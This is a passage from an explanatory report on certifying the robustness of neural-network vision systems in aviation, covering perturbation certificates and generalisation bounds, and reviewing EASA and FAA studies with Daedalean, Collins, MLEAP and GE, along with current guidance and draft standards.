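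Mangal and colleagues reply that stability under tiny changes is a minimal requirement. A change that people can't see and that doesn't alter what the image shows shouldn't alter the output. They also argue that nobody can formally define every change that preserves an image's meaning. A second network could be used to check whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. The argument about formal definitions is weaker for changes that engineers already expect, such as those in brightness, exposure and camera angle, because these have exact formulas.

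The claim that certificates expose defects is well supported when the verifier can find counterexamples. Brückner and colleagues found an altered runway image on which the IoU fell to 0.11, which shows a defect regardless of how useful the certificate is. VerifIoU's sign of instability far from the runway is weaker evidence because it rests on bounds that may be loose, not on an image that actually fails. For the Airbus classifier, too, only the images with counterexamples show a defect, not the larger group that the verifier left undecided.

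Mangal and colleagues also prove that certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack. If an attacker changes each image by at most $\varepsilon$, every image that the network labels correctly and certifies at $\varepsilon$ keeps its correct label, so accuracy cannot fall below the certified share. The proof assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct answer. For a budget of 12.75 grey levels, that is reasonable when the runway is 60 levels brighter than the grass, because erasing the difference takes changes of 30. In fog that reduces the difference to 12, changes of 6 are enough, so the assumption fails.

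The limit also applies only to changes inside the budget and to images like those in the test. VerifIoU's 97.2% seems to come from only 36 boxes at one airport. Even if those boxes were a random sample of all approaches, the true share could be as low as 85%. The 97.2% figure sets no lower limit on accuracy in haze or after a change of exposure.

A certificate calculated in flight would answer part of the objection about noise, because it would apply to the image the camera delivers, including any sensor noise. If the network's label for that image is certified, every image within the budget gets the same label, including the original if an attacker has changed it by no more than the budget. But the calculation has to be fast, which favours Lipschitz certificates over exhaustive proofs.

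Mangal and colleagues consider certification most useful when the network has been trained for it. CIFAR-10 networks with certified training have proofs for noise of 2 and 8 grey levels, so budgets comparable to real sensor noise seem achievable on small images. A certificate for noise of 13 grey levels would also cover combinations of many effects, including dirt, compression and moderate stray light, as long as their total change to each pixel stayed within that limit. Separate proofs for brightness and contrast do not cover such combinations.

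## Robustness analyses in EASA and FAA studies

EASA and the FAA have studied neural networks mainly through joint projects with the companies that build them. These projects gave the agencies access to real products, including a landing system in flight. The resulting reports cover how to develop and check a network in much more depth than how large a perturbation it can withstand. The main project on formal proofs examined a network for mechanical bearings rather than a vision network.

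### EASA's projects with Daedalean

EASA worked with Daedalean, the Swiss company behind the three-stage landing chain, on two projects. The first, from July 2019 to March 2020, used a visual landing guidance system as its example. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a system that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) presents the second project and summarises the first.

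The main result was a "W-shaped" development process. It keeps aviation's usual practice of writing requirements first and verifying them at the end, and adds steps for data and training:

1. Collect and label data that match the requirements.
2. Choose a network design and train it.
3. Test the trained network on separate data and study its failures.
4. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
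5. Verify the converted network, including its accuracy, running time and memory use.
6. Check independently that the engineers used the data correctly throughout.

Robustness evidence belongs mainly in steps 3 and 5. The conversion in step 4 can change the weights, so Cima and colleagues treat preserving performance guarantees during that step as a fundamental requirement.

The guarantees they discuss are mostly about generalisation, meaning performance on new images of the same kind as the test images. A standard bound for $n$ independent test images, with confidence $1-\alpha$, is

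$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{measured error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the last term is 1.2 percentage points, so a measured error rate of 1% means a true rate of at most 2.2%. The bound doesn't cover adversarial examples.

The second report's safety chapter covers out-of-distribution detection, which flags images unlike the training data. This helps with unexpected scenes but may miss adversarial examples, which can look almost identical to normal images. The report has no separate section on adversarial inputs or formal proofs. The main outcomes listed for the 2020 landing project are the W-shaped process, an analysis of generalisation and a way to include network errors in a safety assessment, none of which measures robustness.

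### Flight tests for the FAA

Daedalean also tested its landing system for the FAA. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describe two flights of a Cessna 182 in Florida in March 2021, with FAA researchers present. The flights included standard landings and "robustness tests". The summary reports 18 approaches, but the appendix plots 20. The summary concludes that the system performed well and that the team understood the failures, but it gives no failure rate.

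These flights tested robustness to natural conditions, not adversarial attacks. The camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 ms, so its images from the difficult second flight were darker than the scene looked to people on board.

The closest thing to an attack test took place on the ground, where Balduzzi and colleagues altered the cropped runway image with blurred squares and "targeted patches" to measure the network's sensitivity. They then drew heatmaps of the results for approaches in Brno, Buochs and Florida. Such a heatmap can show that a network relies on a nearby road instead of the runway. Finding the worst possible error also requires a search for the most damaging pattern, as in the patch attacks on other detectors.

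The report's tables cover network errors, generalisation guarantees and how long errors persist from frame to frame, but none is devoted to robustness within a stated perturbation budget. The persistence figures matter for the generalisation bound because it assumes independent images. If 50 frames carry as much information as one independent image, 10,000 frames count as 200 independent images, and the last term in the formula above grows from 1.2 to 8.7 percentage points.

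### Formal proofs for a bearing monitor

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (April 2023) describes a project with the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace on formal methods, a family of techniques that includes exhaustive proofs. Collins supplied a deep network for the analysis. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use in maintenance on the ground, and is not a vision network.

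The project applied formal methods to three kinds of property: stability, robustness and intended behaviour. A stability property for such a network could take the form

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le \tau \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $f(x)$ is the estimated life and $\tau$ is the largest acceptable change. An intended-behaviour property might require that stronger vibration never lengthens the estimated life. Rules like this are easy to write when each input is a sensor reading with a physical meaning. They are much harder to write for a camera, since a brighter pixel means nothing by itself.

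EASA presents the demonstrations as concrete evidence that formal methods, supported by statistical techniques, can help verify a network. But it concludes that the tools need further development, particularly for networks with many inputs. The project recommends no specific tool. It shows that formal methods can fit into an aviation verification process, but provides no evidence that they work on runway images.

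The meaning of "robustness" also varies. In slides about the project, Collins Aerospace (2023) defines it as how a system responds to inputs near the boundary of its ODD, and compares this with the abnormal-input tests in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. By that definition, the LARD 2.0 tests on Extended ODD runways are closer to a robustness test than a proof about noise on a normal image is.

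### MLEAP's findings on robustness tools

EASA's largest study of these methods was MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem et al., 2024) describes three test cases: transcribing air traffic control speech, avoiding collisions between drones, and finding damage in images of aircraft. Only the last is a vision case, and it helps maintenance inspectors find dents and lightning damage, so its images are very different from views of a runway on approach.

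The consortium rated three groups of methods. Empirical methods include field trials and expert judgement, statistical methods calculate performance measures on test data, and formal methods include the verifiers used on runway detectors.

| Purpose | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the trained network | Limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Robustness in unusual cases | Specific catastrophic scenarios only | Suitable | Possible in combination with statistical methods |
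| Proving which states a system can reach | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Scaling up | Needs people | Possible by sampling | Possible, but only locally |

These ratings are judgements made before testing. "Locally" means that a proof usually covers only the surroundings of one input, like the certificates for individual runway images. Galibert and colleagues say that wider proofs are possible in some cases with few input variables. For example, dividing each of the five input variables of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance case, into ten ranges gives 100,000 combinations, which software could check one by one. Doing the same for the 1,024 pixels of the Airbus taxiing classifier would give 10¹⁰²⁴ combinations.

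They also found that most formal tools were still academic, though a few industrial products were emerging. They recommended combining methods, using sampling to cover more of the input space and proofs to give stronger guarantees at selected points.

The summary sets a target of 95% accuracy for damage detection but gives no robustness figure for the detector. From the experiments in chapter 6 of the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP final report* (2024), Galibert and colleagues conclude that applicants can meaningfully apply EASA's stability and robustness requirements. This conclusion doesn't establish how large a perturbation any aircraft vision network can tolerate.

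### A runway-alignment network in a 2026 FAA study

The network in the most recent FAA case is more like those in the published proofs. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The team, from GE Aerospace and GE Vernova, assumed design assurance level A, the strictest level, because a failure could be catastrophic.

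The team used a public network with the same 8 × 16 pixel input and simulated runway as the taxiing network that Katz and colleagues verified. They reported its error in four lighting conditions, along with the errors of versions trained on only one condition. The table gives the mean squared error, summed over sideways position and heading.

| Training images | Afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
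|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Training on all four conditions helps greatly at night, but the squared error there is still four to six times as high as in the other conditions, so the typical error is roughly twice as large. A faint centreline is the likely cause, as in Chakraborty and Bansal's night tests.

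Paul and colleagues list "ANN Robustness Failure" as a hazard and give noise, tilt and stretching as example causes. To address it, they require the training data to cover "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that could affect the output. This requirement leaves out deliberate attacks like those Julian and colleagues used to make a similar taxiing network steer off the runway.

The system also has three cameras, each with its own perception unit. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. This would catch independent faults, but if all three units run the same network, a faint centreline could cause the same error in each. The estimates would then agree, and the system would give no warning.

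The study's main product is a safety argument with three parts: the requirements capture what users need, the network meets those requirements, and nothing else in the network has an unacceptable effect. A robustness certificate could support the second part, where engineers link local properties of the network to system safety. Paul and colleagues don't prescribe a tool or method for producing that evidence.

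### Developers as assessors

In most of these studies, the company that built the network also helped to write the assessment.

| Study | Source of the network | Who wrote the report | Agency's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cima and colleagues | Daedalean | Six people from EASA and seven from Daedalean | Co-author |
| Balduzzi and colleagues | Daedalean | Sixteen people from Daedalean | Sponsor; attended the flights |
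| ForMuLA | Collins Aerospace | EASA and Collins Aerospace | Partner |
| Galibert and colleagues | Airbus and open-source projects | The MLEAP consortium | Client |
| Paul and colleagues | Public research data and models | Nine people from GE companies | Sponsor |

The developers know their systems well, and they disclose some findings against their own interest. Balduzzi and colleagues, for example, show the network's worst errors, as well as unusual images that the monitor failed to flag. Those reported failures are more convincing than the general statement that the system performed well.

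Commercial interests also affect what the companies study and publish. Collins Aerospace lists "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among its goals for ForMuLA. The public version of the first Daedalean report contains 104 of the full report's 135 pages. According to EASA's page on *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024), the second report's appendix on graphics processors stayed confidential until January 2024. Companies can still publish robustness figures while keeping product details secret, as the Airbus studies did with proof rates for each budget.

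None of these reports is an approval. The FAA reports include a notice that they are not FAA policy, and the second Daedalean report states that it creates no expectation of future certification. MLEAP's findings are the opinion of its contractors, although EASA planned to use them in its rulemaking.

### Stability and robustness in current guidance

EASA's latest finished guidance is Issue 2 of its AI Concept Paper, from March 2024. An annex uses Daedalean's landing system as a worked example. Galibert and colleagues explain that the guidance treats stability and robustness as separate properties. Stability mainly concerns regular inputs, while robustness concerns adverse ones, including rare cases, inputs from outside the expected range and adversarial examples. ISO and IEC standards tend to call both "robustness".

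The guidance also distinguishes between the training algorithm, the trained network and the "inference model", which is the version of the network that runs on the aircraft. A proof that noise cannot change the label of a normal runway image would fit best under the stability of the trained network. It wouldn't cover the training algorithm, which is probably too large for formal methods, according to MLEAP.

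Newer texts are still proposals:

- In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.
- In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

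In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists "robustness testing" as part of the evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain. EASA suggests asking applicants how they verify that a model performs well enough while "meeting generalisation and robustness properties". It sets no perturbation budget or pass mark in the paper, and asks for evidence in proportion to the risk.

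*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA final report from June 2026, evaluates existing verification methods and describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

The industry standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), which invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025, calls ED-324 a "process standard". Such standards usually specify the steps a developer must carry out and document, so the applicant may have to propose and justify any numerical limit on perturbations.

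The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, so its requirements on stability and robustness were not yet final. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives June 2027 as the target for a companion document with supporting information.
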